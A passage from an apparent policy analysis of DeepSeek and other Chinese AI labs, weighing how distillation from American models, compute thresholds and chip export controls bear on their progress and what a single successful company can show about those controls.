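Some of DeepSeek's efficiency does not depend on copying. V3's mixture-of-experts design saves the same number of operations whatever text the model learns from, and R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate. But distillation could explain why DeepSeek's models perform as well as they do for the number of operations used.

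If that contribution was large, the compute used for V4 understates the compute needed to reach the same ability for the first time. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a new kind of model, and a follower then distils it with 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute ceiling that prevented the first run would also prevent the second model, at least until somebody found another way to build it. A threshold that imposes duties but doesn't ban training would cover the first developer but could easily miss the follower.

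Rules on American developers would then affect DeepSeek indirectly. A law could require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to detect and cut off customers who collect answers on a large scale. If DeepSeek depended on those answers, its progress would slow. Chip controls can't cut off the answers, because the American companies generate them on their own chips.

A follower that depends on distillation may also lag most where the stronger model refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits. American developers restrict how much their models help with hacking, so the models' answers would contain fewer good examples of it to train on. Nobody has shown that this explains Kimi K3's results, and Moonshot may have put less effort into training it for that task.

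Followers can gain from a leader without copying its models' answers. Rhodium Group points out that OpenAI had presented o1 four months before R1, so DeepSeek knew that the approach worked. Cutting off access to American models would not have prevented DeepSeek from learning this.

### What one company cannot establish

DeepSeek became well known because it succeeded. A Chinese start-up that gave up for lack of chips would have left no model to test, so studying DeepSeek alone makes chip controls look less effective than they may have been across the industry. Even successful companies have struggled to serve their users. Hindustan Times reports that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and apologised in October for limiting use of an updated version.

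DeepSeek's low training costs also don't show that any small group could train a similar model as cheaply. The company began with thousands of A100s and a team skilled enough to rewrite the software that moves data between chips. A group that copied its published methods would still need engineers able to make them work.

The next year will be harder to interpret than the last two. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect in November 2026, while American companies were trying to prevent distillation. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, says the two together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. DeepSeek is also moving to Huawei's training chips. If V5 trails further behind than V4 did, the cause could be the chip rule, the loss of access to American models or trouble with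 the new hardware. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to compare several Chinese companies that use different chips and training methods.
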